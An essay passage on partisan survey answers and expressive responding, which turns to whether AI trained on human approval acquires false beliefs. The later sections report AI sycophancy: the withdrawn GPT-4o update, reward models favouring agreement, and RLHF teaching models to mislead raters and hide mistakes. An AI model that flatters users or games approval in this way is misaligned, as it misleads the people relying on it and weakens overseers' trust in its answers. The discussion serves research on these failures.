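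The second experiment, in 2012, involved 795 partisans recruited online. One group received a flat fee, a second received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer, and a third received the same payments for correct answers plus a fifth to a third as much for each "don't know". The gap between the parties was 14.5 percent of the scale in the flat-fee group. It was 5.8 percent in the group paid only for correct answers and 2.8 percent in the group also paid for "don't know", which are 60 and 80 percent smaller than the flat-fee gap.

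Participants in the third group answered by moving a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess had about a one in five chance of being right. Nearly half of their answers were "don't know", and the share was still 46 percent when "don't know" paid only a fifth as much as a correct answer. Anyone with a useful idea of the answer could then have expected to earn more by guessing. Many participants therefore probably had almost no idea.

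The 80 percent figure needs some care because Bullock and colleagues placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, so each one automatically narrowed the gap. A Republican who leaned slightly towards his party's answer but preferred the certain payment for saying "don't know" would count as having no partisan opinion.

Bullock and colleagues concluded that factual disagreements between the parties "may be more illusory than real", and that worries about voters' ability to hold politicians to account are overstated. Caplan saw the same experiments as support for his theory. He thinks that partisans believe their answers but are intellectually lazy until mistakes cost them money, and he finds it implausible that such self-righteous people are deliberately lying. He adds that nobody pays voters to be accurate, so an election resembles the experiments' unpaid condition.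 He argues that whether the bias is insincere or irrational makes no difference to the quality of democratic decisions.

Caplan is right that elections resemble the unpaid condition, but whether people believe what they say could still affect how they vote. A Democrat who denies in a survey that the economy is growing under a Republican president can take that growth into account when she votes, but only if she privately knows about it.

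Bullock and colleagues found that unpaid answers predicted how people intended to vote better than paid ones did. Among unpaid participants, those whose answers were one standard deviation more Democratic were 22 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Barack Obama. Among paid participants, the difference was 13 points. The unpaid answers may have been partly another way of declaring a vote. But they may also have been beliefs that would guide people's votes, and payment may have changed them only temporarily.

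### Wrong on purpose or lazy

Asking people to be accurate can shrink the gap between the parties' answers about as much as paying them for correct ones. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2013) asked Americans about unemployment, the national debt and similar subjects in 2004 and 2008. They offered some people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In 2008 they offered another group no money but said that accurate answers were really important for the research. The money and the request each cut the gap by about half, and the researchers couldn't detect a difference between the two effects.

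This is awkward for Caplan, because participants lost nothing by ignoring the request. If the request was enough to make them less partisan, the fall in bias when researchers pay may have little to do with the money at stake. Prior and colleagues suggest that many people treat a question about the economy as a chance to give their opinion of the president, unless they have some sign that it is a test of fact. The results for different question wordings support this. When the questions didn't mention Bush, the money and the request together reduced the difference in how often Democrats and Republicans overstated economic problems from 16 percentage points to 5. When the questions did mention him, the difference fell only from 22 points to 16.

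When respondents were neither paid for correct answers nor asked to answer accurately, the gap between the parties was largest among people who knew a lot about politics. When they were paid or asked, the gap was about the same at every level of knowledge. Some of the extra polarisation that surveys find among well-informed people may therefore arise when they answer questions rather than when they form their beliefs. Prior and colleagues tested this only on economic questions, but their result is a reason for caution about surveys in which the most scientifically literate partisans disagree most about the climate.

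The incentives did not always make people more accurate. Fairly knowledgeable Republicans became more likely to overstate the country's economic problems, so their answers became less partisan but also less correct. They can't have been hiding the right answer while Bush was in office, since they didn't give it when they had a reason to. Prior and colleagues infer that these Republicans had been guessing on the assumption that the economy must be good under a Republican president, and tried a different rule when accuracy mattered. They may instead have privately held too gloomy a view, hidden it behind a cheerful answer, and revealed it when they were paid.

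Prior and colleagues describe partisans as "either wrong on purpose or lazy" and think both types exist. Political scientists now call the lazy version congenial inference: working out an answer on the spot from premises that suit one's party. A person who does this isn't lying, but she may have had no belief on the subject until someone asked her. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, concludes that partisan answers often don't reflect sincere and considered disagreement, but that it is hard to establish what they do reflect.

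### A question with a visible answer

Researchers can rule out honest error by asking about something anyone can see. In January 2017, the White House press secretary claimed that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, surveyed 1,388 Americans over the next two days. They showed half of them unlabeled photographs of the crowds at Trump's and Obama's inaugurations and asked which contained more people. Trump's crowd was visibly smaller, but 15 percent of Trump voters chose the photograph of it, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3 percent of people who hadn't voted.

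Carelessness should have affected all three groups about equally, so roughly 12 percent of Trump voters seem to have given an answer they could see was false. Ross and Levy repeated the experiment in 2023 and again found the effect, though it was smaller, according to a record of replications of the journal version, *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018).

The other half of the sample had to say which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41 percent of Trump voters got this wrong. People who hadn't seen the pictures before could make this mistake honestly, and 21 percent of nonvoters also made it. A Trump voter might have assumed that Trump was popular and so must have had the bigger crowd, an inference that suited his politics. The gap between 15 and 41 percent suggests that when the answer to a question isn't visible, outright pretence explains only some of the partisan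 answers. Most Trump voters also would not deny what was in front of them, even in a survey where denying it had no consequences.

### What people read when accuracy pays

If people only pretend to trust their party's version of the facts, they should turn to other sources when they need a correct answer. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, tested this by letting participants search for information before each question and paying some of them for accuracy. Cheerleading, or giving insincere answers that favor one's party, widened the partisan gap in answers somewhat, but paying for accuracy didn't change where partisans looked for information.

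A follow-up, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, describes a similar experiment on COVID-19 in July 2020. Before answering each of five questions, 1,447 partisans chose to read one report from the left-leaning Huffington Post, a right-leaning outlet such as Fox News, one of two mainstream outlets or a public health expert. Without payment, Republicans were 34 percentage points more likely than Democrats to choose the right-leaning report. Payments of 25 cents or $1 for each correct answer had no significant effect on these choices. Accuracy rose by only 1 point with the smaller payment and 3 points with the larger one. The share of correct answers to each question differed between the parties by an average of 29 points.

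A Republican who secretly thought Fox News unreliable would have had a reason to read the health expert when a dollar was at stake. Few people switched, which suggests that most trusted their usual sources but doesn't show why. Some may have been protecting their identity, while others may have been trying to be accurate but relying on sources that misled them. The researchers accept that their results fit both explanations.

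The pandemic also gave people a personal reason to get the facts right, yet the parties were almost as far apart on it as on subjects such as immigration and unemployment, where the average difference was 32 points. This is weaker evidence against Caplan than it seems, because not every question about the virus affected anyone's safety. Someone who wrongly believed that hydroxychloroquine was an accepted treatment might make a dangerous decision, but a mistake about whether the virus was man-made would probably not change what she did. In a PsyPost interview, *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, Peterson said that partisan divisions might shrink more on subjects where mistakes have serious enough consequences.

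### Claims that the 2020 election was stolen

Paying for correct answers is a poor test of belief in a conspiracy. Someone who thinks officials covered up election fraud can still guess which answer the researchers will count as correct and give it to collect the money. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, therefore used several other methods to test whether Republicans believed that Joe Biden had won in 2020 only because of fraud.

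One method lets almost all participants keep their opinion of a claim private. The researchers showed participants a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. For a randomly chosen group, the list included the claim that Biden won only because of fraud. The difference in average counts between this group and the rest estimates the share of people who accept the claim. By this estimate, 52.7 percent of Republicans accepted it, compared with 55 percent of those asked directly. The standard error of the difference between these percentages was 5 points, so the method could have missed a moderate amount of pretence.

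Asking people to answer honestly also made no detectable difference. Neither did letting them first say that electing Biden was the wrong decision, which should have satisfied anyone who was using the fraud question to complain about the result.

Graham and Yair then let people bet on the future. In late November 2020, Trump's allies were predicting that evidence of fraud would keep him in office, and 26.6 percent of Republicans in the survey said he would be president on January 21. The researchers then offered everyone a choice of two free tickets for a $100 draw, one that could win only if Trump was president that day and one that could win only if Biden was. Of the Republicans, 20.9 percent chose the Trump ticket, so about a fifth of those who had predicted he would stay in office abandoned the prediction when money depended on it.

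In July 2021, a rumour spread that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Among Republicans, 14.9 percent of those asked only for a prediction said he would, and 14.5 percent of those who chose a ticket for a $500 draw bet that he would. The incentive was small, since a ticket was worth about 10 cents if there was one prize for all 4,885 participants. But Bullock and colleagues had more than halved the partisan gap on economic and similar questions with payments of about that size. The believers in Trump's return seem to have been much more attached to their answer than Bullock's participants were to theirs.

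A bet on an event avoids the problem of who decides what is true, but it tests a slightly different belief. More than half of the Republicans in the same survey agreed that fraud had decided the election, while only about one in seven bet on Trump's return. Those who agreed but didn't bet on his return may have sincerely believed in the fraud and doubted that any court would act on it, so the bets are weak evidence that they were insincere.

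People can also believe something sincerely without being sure of it. Graham and Yair found that about half of the people who endorsed the fraud claim were confident it was true, and the other half thought it more likely than not. A survey that reports only the share who agree doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

### Why the results differ

Experiments published since 2024 have produced inconsistent results. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan 2025) describes a study in which Graham asked more than 2,500 Americans to predict economic figures that the government hadn't yet released. Without a bonus for accuracy, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats. With a $2 bonus for a correct prediction, the difference was 0.38, and the change was not statistically significant.

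The bonus made people spend longer on the questions and look up more information, but the thoughts they wrote down before answering were no more balanced. This is hard to reconcile with Caplan's view, because he expects people to become more objective, not just to try harder.

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, report almost the opposite. In a preliminary study around the 2024 presidential election, rewards for accuracy reduced the partisan gap in inflation expectations by about 70 percent. Both experiments concerned the economic future, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. They took place at different stages of the political cycle and measured expectations differently, and either could matter.

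The effect of paying people for accuracy may also depend on how familiar the claims are. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, note that many earlier experiments used published statistics or news stories that fact-checkers had already debunked, so participants may have known the truth and withheld it. People who see a new claim they can't easily check have no better answer to withhold. Stein and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy did not remove their partisan bias about such claims.

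Graham has also reanalysed 44 studies covering 242 survey questions. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises the results. On average, payments, honesty requests and similar methods reduced the measured partisan bias by about 25 percent, less than half the reduction Bullock and colleagues obtained by paying for correct answers. Expressive responding was no more common among strong partisans or educated people, although both cheerleading and congenial inference would lead us to expect it to be.

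The best estimate from this research is therefore that most partisan answers don't change when researchers try to stop people pretending. But the 75 percent of the gap that remains may not all be firm belief. People who don't know the answer may still guess in their party's favour when they are paid for correct answers, as the model of Bullock and colleagues predicts, and most of the experiments didn't pay them to admit that they didn't know.

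Even insincere statements can lead other people to hold sincere beliefs. *Moral Inversion* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a situation in which people gain by endorsing a false account and others treat their endorsements as evidence. In the main version of the model, larger rewards for endorsing the account make a group more likely to settle on it, and make the group's agreement a worse guide to the truth. This can happen even if everyone understands the rewards and allows for them correctly. In other versions, people learn so little from endorsements that they keep relying on their own evidence, and moderate increases in the rewards can have the opposite effect. The main version suggests that a claim some partisans repeat to annoy their opponents could convince others on their own side.

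### Whether bias falls as the price rises

The payment experiments do not clearly support Caplan's theory, whichever way people respond. If people abandon a partisan answer when they are paid to be correct, they may never have believed it. If they keep it, as the Republicans who bet on Trump's return did, their belief is probably sincere, but the money at stake did not change it. To support his theory, an experiment would have to show that people sincerely hold a belief when being wrong costs them nothing and sincerely give it up when being wrong is expensive.

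Caplan predicts that larger payments will have larger effects. In Bullock and colleagues' second experiment, the partisan gap was 56 percent smaller with a payment of 10 cents than with a flat fee, and 80 percent smaller with a payment of $1. This fits the prediction, but the difference between the two payments was only marginally significant, and 75 cents had less effect than 10 cents. In the COVID-19 survey, $1 improved accuracy slightly more than 25 cents did on questions about the virus, and slightly less on other political questions.

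Most of the effect in Bullock and colleagues' experiment thus came from the first 10 cents. This pattern fits both Caplan's near-neoclassical demand curve, on which people give up nearly all their irrationality once it costs them a modest amount of money, and cheerleading that people don't value much. Since Prior and colleagues got a similar effect by politely asking for accurate answers, the payments may have worked partly by reminding people that accuracy matters, whatever the amount.

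Results from experiments outside politics are also mixed. The main finding of Camerer and Hogarth's review is that incentives have no typical effect, but Caplan emphasises parts of the review that better support his view. When people have to spend real money, for instance, they buy much less than they said they would. Incentives also tend to improve performance on easy problems, though they can worsen it on hard ones. Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth compared increasing an incentive to travelling faster, which takes a person further from her destination if she is going the wrong way.

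Caplan replies that the public's economic errors are easy to overcome, and that people do so in daily life. Hardly anyone refuses to buy a household appliance on the grounds that it destroys jobs. But a shopper who buys a dishwasher may still believe that such machines cause unemployment. The belief doesn't govern her shopping, because she wants clean plates and her purchase won't noticeably affect the labour market.

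Caplan also looks for the slope in history. The Jains, followers of an ancient Indian religion, divided over whether religious duty required them to go naked, as one of their founding prophets had. The stricter branch lived in the south, and the branch that allowed a garment lived in the colder north. Caplan suggests that the northerners examined the doctrine more sceptically because it made them uncomfortable. He may be right, but the textbook he quotes also mentions the influence of northern society, and we can't tell from one pair of sects whether the cold or the society mattered more.

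### "Want to bet?"

In Caplan's most familiar example, someone insists that poverty in the Third World is sure to get worse over the next decade. Her opponent asks her to bet on it at ten-to-one odds. She would pay him $1,000 if she was wrong and receive $100 if she was right.

Suppose someone can bet on her belief, winning $100 if it is true and losing $1,000 if it is false. If she is 99 percent confident, the bet is worth 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $1,000, or $89, to her on average. If she is 80 percent confident, she can expect to lose $120. The bet breaks even at a confidence of 10/11, or about 91 percent, so someone who is really sure should accept it, but most people refuse.

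When someone backs away from a claim after being offered a bet on it, one explanation is that she never meant what she said. Caplan thinks it more likely that she believed it until the offer activated her standby rationality. She then noticed that she could lose money and that she had never examined the belief closely, and she became less confident, whether or not she admitted it.

She may also refuse the bet for more innocent reasons. She may be unable to afford losing $1,000, dislike gambling, or doubt that her opponent will pay in ten years. The two may disagree about how to measure poverty. Her opponent may also be eager to bet because he knows something she doesn't, in which case his offer is evidence that she is wrong and she can reasonably become less confident.

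Graham and Yair's free tickets avoid most of these problems, because participants couldn't lose money and the result was easy to check. But a choice between two equal prizes shows only which outcome a person thinks is more likely. To find out whether she is sure, researchers could let her choose between a ticket that pays $10 if poverty gets worse and one that pays $100 if it doesn't. She should choose the $10 ticket only if she is at least 91 percent confident, the same threshold as in Caplan's bet.

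A refusal would still not show whether the offer had changed her belief or revealed that she had only been pretending to hold it. Asking her again after the offer was withdrawn wouldn't settle it either. If she stayed doubtful, the offer had probably changed her mind, but if she became certain again, Caplan could say that she had gone back to the comfortable belief once no money was at stake.

Limiting response time might better distinguish pretence from sincere belief. People who are pretending can give their real answer immediately, whereas people who believe their first answer need time to reconsider it. If paying for correct answers changed responses as much in five seconds as in five minutes, pretence would be the likelier explanation. Bullock and colleagues gave participants 20 seconds per question, which is hardly enough to re-examine a political conviction but may be enough to improve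 a careless guess.

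## The argument that AI trained on approval would form beliefs in the same way

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argues that training corrects an AI's false beliefs much more reliably than its bad goals. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he reasons that a system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and "reality hits back". The training algorithm measures the error and adjusts the system to reduce it. Bad goals don't get this correction, he argues, because a system that has them can pass every test its developers set and then act badly in a situation they never tested.

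An AI's mistakes are plausibly exposed when its beliefs lead to predictions that somebody checks. For example, a model that misunderstands a programming language writes code that fails. But a chatbot could discuss the afterlife or the long-run effects of tariffs with millions of people without any outcome exposing a mistake. If its training also rewards answers that people like, the chatbot is in a similar position to Caplan's voters and Kahan's partisans, who lose nothing by being wrong and gain something from the error.

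The argument that such a model would acquire false beliefs as people do has four premises:

1. Where raters can't check an answer, approval training rewards what they like, whether or not it is true.
2. On those questions, nothing else in training penalises the error.
3. The training changes what the model treats as true, and not only what it states.
4. The change lasts.

A model that merely flatters people would fit the first two premises but not the third.

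### What raters reward when they cannot check

Much of the later research on raters builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. They had a language model compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer they chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also improved that chance.

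In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and paired a helpful correction of each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The preference model for Anthropic's Claude 2, which predicts ratings during training, favoured the agreeing answer 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score.

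The misconceptions belonged to an imaginary user, so the crowdworkers had no stake in them. They seem to have made honest mistakes, of the kind Friedman attributes to voters. The effect on the model is the same, because training rewards the false answer whether the rater felt flattered by it or mistakenly believed it.

More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than people often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human ratings. For each, they took how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, and only 1.5 points in Community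 Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, in which case agreeing isn't sycophancy.

The collections differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals and personal relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently when choosing an answer for themselves than when a researcher has asked them to consider values. Similarly, Prior and colleagues found that asking survey respondents to be accurate halved the partisan gap.

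A rater has little personal reason to be careful, because hers is one rating among thousands and other people bear the consequences if she approves a false answer. She may also not notice her own bias. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political topics in which people tended to see chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. Asking such raters to penalise bias could make the problem worse, because they may mark down answers they disagree with.

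Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out, as uninformed votes do in the miracle of aggregation, but their shared biases do not. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to remove shared biases, argues that ordinary preference training amplifies them because it treats every rating as evidence of quality.

Developers can replace human raters with a second model, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that the trained model then inherits the second model's blind spots. For example, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for various desirable values, its instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on instructions for 20 values that they expected to increase inappropriate agreement.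 It agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent when the instructions favoured the opposite values. Values picked at random increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### How a modest preference becomes the usual answer

Even a mild preference among raters can greatly change what a model says. In standard RLHF, the algorithm looks for the model that maximises

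expected reward − β × distance from the starting model,

where the distance measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and β sets how heavily that counts against it. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If there are only two answers, one flattering and one accurate, then

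new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(reward gap ÷ β).

Suppose the model starts out giving the flattering answer 30 percent of the time, so the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The flattering answer earns 0.5 more reward than the accurate one, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which raises them to 3.17. The model then gives the flattering answer 76 percent of the time.

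A mild preference for flattery among raters is enough to produce the reward gap in this example. Developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model to infer rewards from raters' comparisons of answers, and in that model a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the flattering answer 62 percent of the time. After training on that gap, the AI in the example flatters 76 percent of the time. A smaller β would raise that share further, to more than 98 percent at a β of 0.1.

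Under the same formula, training can also reduce flattery. If raters prefer the accurate answer by the same margin, the 30 percent falls to about 5 percent. Because the result depends on which answer is preferred, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured which one real reward models favour in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (their β is the inverse of the one used here). They took quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

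They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On the prompts where agreement had scored higher, the chosen response agreed with the user more often as the number of candidates grew. On the others, it agreed less often. The experiment supports the formula, but optimising for approval discouraged sycophancy on most of these prompts. These were questions with known answers, though, and on questions that nobody can check, reward models have less accurate feedback to learn from, and agreement may score higher more often.

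Shapira and colleagues add that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is confident of the truth. If the model flatters only 1 percent of the time, the reward gap in the example raises this to 7 percent, compared with the rise from 30 to 76 percent. But with β at 0.1, even this model would flatter 60 percent of the time.

Training on approval can also reward a model for hiding its mistakes better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this training made answers more convincing to people who had three to ten minutes to check them, but no more correct.

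### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

When a developer gives approval more weight, the model can begin to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT users saw this happen with an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update had done well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

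The episode is good evidence that user approval can favour answers the developer itself considers bad. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up reward contributed to the problem, since OpenAI changed several things at once.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Taken literally, "disingenuous" means that the model was stating things it did not treat as true. OpenAI gave no evidence for this, and the answers would have looked the same to users if the model's internal beliefs had changed too.

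### Whether anything else penalises the error

Pre-training is the obvious place to look for a correction, since it penalises every wrong prediction. But the predictions are about text. Suppose that 70 percent of the documents that discuss some claim assert it and the rest deny it. If a model gives probability q to an assertion, its average penalty is

−0.7 × ln q − 0.3 × ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q is 0.7. Whether the claim is true makes no difference to the formula.

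A good model would also use context to predict one age for the earth in a creationist sermon and another in a geology textbook. The training algorithm would penalise it for predicting the geologists' figure in the sermon. So pre-training rewards representing who believes what, and doesn't directly require the model to adopt either belief.

It may still do so indirectly. The earth's true age helps explain what people write about radioactive decay, fossils and the movement of continents, so a model that has inferred it can predict many kinds of text better. Yudkowsky's argument applies here even though almost nobody acts on the age of the earth. A claim about the afterlife has few such connections. Beliefs about tariffs lie in between, because text about prices and trade contains evidence on them, but the evidence is hard to interpret.

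Pre-training can therefore penalise a model for a false belief that would have no consequences for a person. The premise that nothing else penalises the error holds best for isolated claims, and there are fewer of these than claims a voter can safely get wrong.

To reward correct answers after pre-training, developers need a person or another model to judge what is correct when no outcome can show it. Rewarding accuracy on checkable questions might also make a model more careful about questions that can't be checked.

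The argument doesn't need penalties to be absent, only small. Let a be the extra reward for a pleasing false answer, c the penalty if something in training exposes it, and q the chance of that happening. The reward gap is then a − q × c. Suppose a is 0.5 and c is 5. With β at 0.25 and flattery starting at 30 percent, as before, the outcomes would be:

| Chance that training exposes the error | Reward gap | How often the model gives the false answer afterwards |
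|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 76% |
| 1% | 0.45 | 72% |
| 10% | 0 | 30% |
| 20% | −0.5 | 5% |

This is close to Caplan's account of voting, in which a large loss hardly matters to a voter who has almost no chance of causing it.

The calculation assumes that a model is penalized for the falsehood itself. Parris (2026) points out in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* that training usually combines every complaint into a single score, so a low score may mean that an answer was false, slow, badly formatted or unwelcome. Penalties for error could then teach a model to avoid displeasing people, which the approval reward already teaches. Parris offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments.

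### Flattery that follows the user

If one user believes the earth began in 4004 BC and another accepts the geologists' figure, a chatbot can please both only by giving them different answers. A fixed belief in 4004 BC would please only the first user. To flatter everyone, the model has to track what each user thinks, and it can do that whatever it treats as the earth's true age, or even with no settled view.

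Shapira and colleagues describe the bias in ratings as a preference for responses that endorse whatever stance the user has signalled, not a tilt toward one side of a debate. Raters with this preference would reward a model for agreeing with a supporter of gun control and for agreeing with an opponent. Training on their ratings gives the model no reason to adopt either view.

Experiments with user profiles fit this account. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from a fictional person, written to elicit agreement, with or without a one-paragraph description of that person. Adding the description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference. The effect fell to 3.9 points when a long series of science and coding questions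 separated the description from the message.

Some of the extra agreement was not tailored to the user. Earlier conversation with a different fictional person also raised agreement, by around 2 points, so talking about personal matters may make models somewhat more agreeable in general.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from training on approval. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares five base models with their post-trained versions. Four of the base models changed their answers in response to misleading cues only 0.2 to 4 percent as often as their post-trained versions. This suggests that post-training is the main source. But training on approval is only one part of post-training, and in the models Yang and colleagues tested, most of the sycophancy appeared before that part.

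Flattery tailored to each user is therefore unlikely to give a model false beliefs, though it is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. A model that flatters this way resembles a guest who agrees with everyone at a party, whereas Kahan's partisan agrees with one group and argues with the other.

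### A bias that all raters share

Suppose instead that nearly all raters share what Caplan calls make-work bias and think that labour-saving machines make a country poorer. An answer that blames machines for poverty would then score well whoever asked. A single false belief would lead the model to the approved answer every time, without adjusting to the user.

A model trained on approval could also form accurate beliefs and still give everyone the popular answer. It would write the same text and earn the same reward as a model that believed the popular answer. The penalty for moving away from the starting model would also be the same for both, because it depends only on the answers.

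In his essay, Yudkowsky argues that raters make systematic errors, and that the best way to predict their ratings is to understand those errors. This is a reason to expect a model trained on approval to understand raters' mistakes without sharing them. For example, it can use an accurate belief about why people fear machines to please them.

Whether training on approval changes a model's belief, or only what it says, may depend on how many other answers rely on that belief. A model that came to believe that machines make people poorer might also do worse on economics exams, business forecasts and historical questions, where developers can check the answers. It would avoid those errors if it changed only what it says about machines in conversation. But if a claim affects hardly any other answers, and pre-training left the model undecided about it, the model may have no accurate belief to preserve,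 and training could lead it to believe what the raters favour. These isolated claims are the counterpart of the beliefs that Caplan's voters can get wrong without harm to themselves.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) looked for biases of this fixed kind in three public reward models, using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The difference was largest on subjects such as climate change, while on taxes the right-leaning statements scored higher.

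Raters' politics can't fully explain why reward models lean left. When Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only on factual truths and falsehoods, with political material removed, 11 of 12 combinations of model and data still leaned left. They found no convincing reason for most of this. The lean isn't necessarily an error, because a reward model that favours the left-leaning statement on climate change may be favouring the one that scientists would endorse.

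Elle (2025) found a different tilt in *Reward Model Perspectives*, which compared the scores of seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The models' scores largely favoured the same groups' opinions, as we would expect if the models shared a bias. But the best match was with Southerners who had less formal education, a group not known for left-wing views. The two studies used different statements and mostly different models, so both results may be right, but together they don't establish that approval training pushes models toward one political side.

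The clearest evidence of a fixed shift comes from international politics. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares base models from seven developers with their post-trained versions. In six cases, post-training moved the model's preferences toward the developer's own country or region, and the base models were often much more neutral. This resembles loyalty to a group, but raters aren't the only possible cause. Developers also choose the example answers and write the rules, and some may have intended this shift.

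*OptimismBench* (2026) compares the forecasts of base models and their chat versions in eleven pairs, and post-training didn't always make the models more optimistic. One small model was pessimistic to begin with and became more so. If raters rewarded comforting beliefs, we might expect post-training to increase optimism, but raters may find balanced or cautious forecasts more convincing than cheerful ones.

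None of these studies shows that a model came to treat a false claim as true. A reward model's score measures what training will encourage, and a chat model's answer doesn't establish what the model believes. Research on models' internals gives some support to the view that training changes what models say more than what they believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work that found that models overrode learned facts only in the last stages of producing an answer, and *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that alignment training left the partisan structure inside one Llama model intact.

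### Whether the change would last

The argument matters only if a false belief persists when the instructions change and survives further training. Any change made by training lasts in a weaker sense, because a model's weights stay fixed after release until the developer trains it again.

OpenAI first responded to the problems with the GPT-4o update by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The company says this quickly mitigated much of the harm. Changing the instructions doesn't alter what a model has learned, so much of the flattery must have depended on context. OpenAI then restored the previous version of the model, so we can't tell from this episode whether further training would have removed the rest.

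The best evidence of persistence is for what models learn before approval training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data and found that such differences were "surprisingly durable".

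This result counts partly against the argument, because it shows that a leaning from pre-training can survive a good deal of later training on human preferences. If approval data can't erase a preference for one word over another, they may not easily replace a belief. However, preferences about what is the greatest thing in the world aren't factual beliefs, and ratings of answers on other subjects do little to change them.

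### No group, no comfort and no choice

Caplan argues that people hold on to illusions because they enjoy them, while Kahan argues that people protect their group's beliefs because they fear losing their friends. A language model has no friends, and nobody has shown that any belief comforts it. If these motives are essential to the human cases, approval training can produce at most a superficial likeness.

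The mechanism differs too. Caplan's voter has some sense of how much an error would harm her, and thinks harder when the harm would be large. In training, the model produces answers and the algorithm strengthens those that score well, so nobody has to weigh truth against pleasure. After training, raising the stakes of a question won't make the model reconsider its answer unless it has learned to respond to stakes. Caplan's demand curve should therefore appear in a single person as the stakes rise, whereas in AI it would appear mainly as a difference between models trained with larger or smaller penalties for error.

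A defender of the argument can reply that only the structure of the incentive matters. Natural selection gave moths the colour of bark even though no moth wanted to hide. Parris similarly treats sycophancy and false confidence purely as results of optimisation, setting aside questions of deception or intent. He compares them to what happens when hospitals pursue patient satisfaction at the expense of accurate diagnosis. A hospital's practices can drift toward whatever its managers measure, even though the hospital itself has no feelings about its patients' illnesses.

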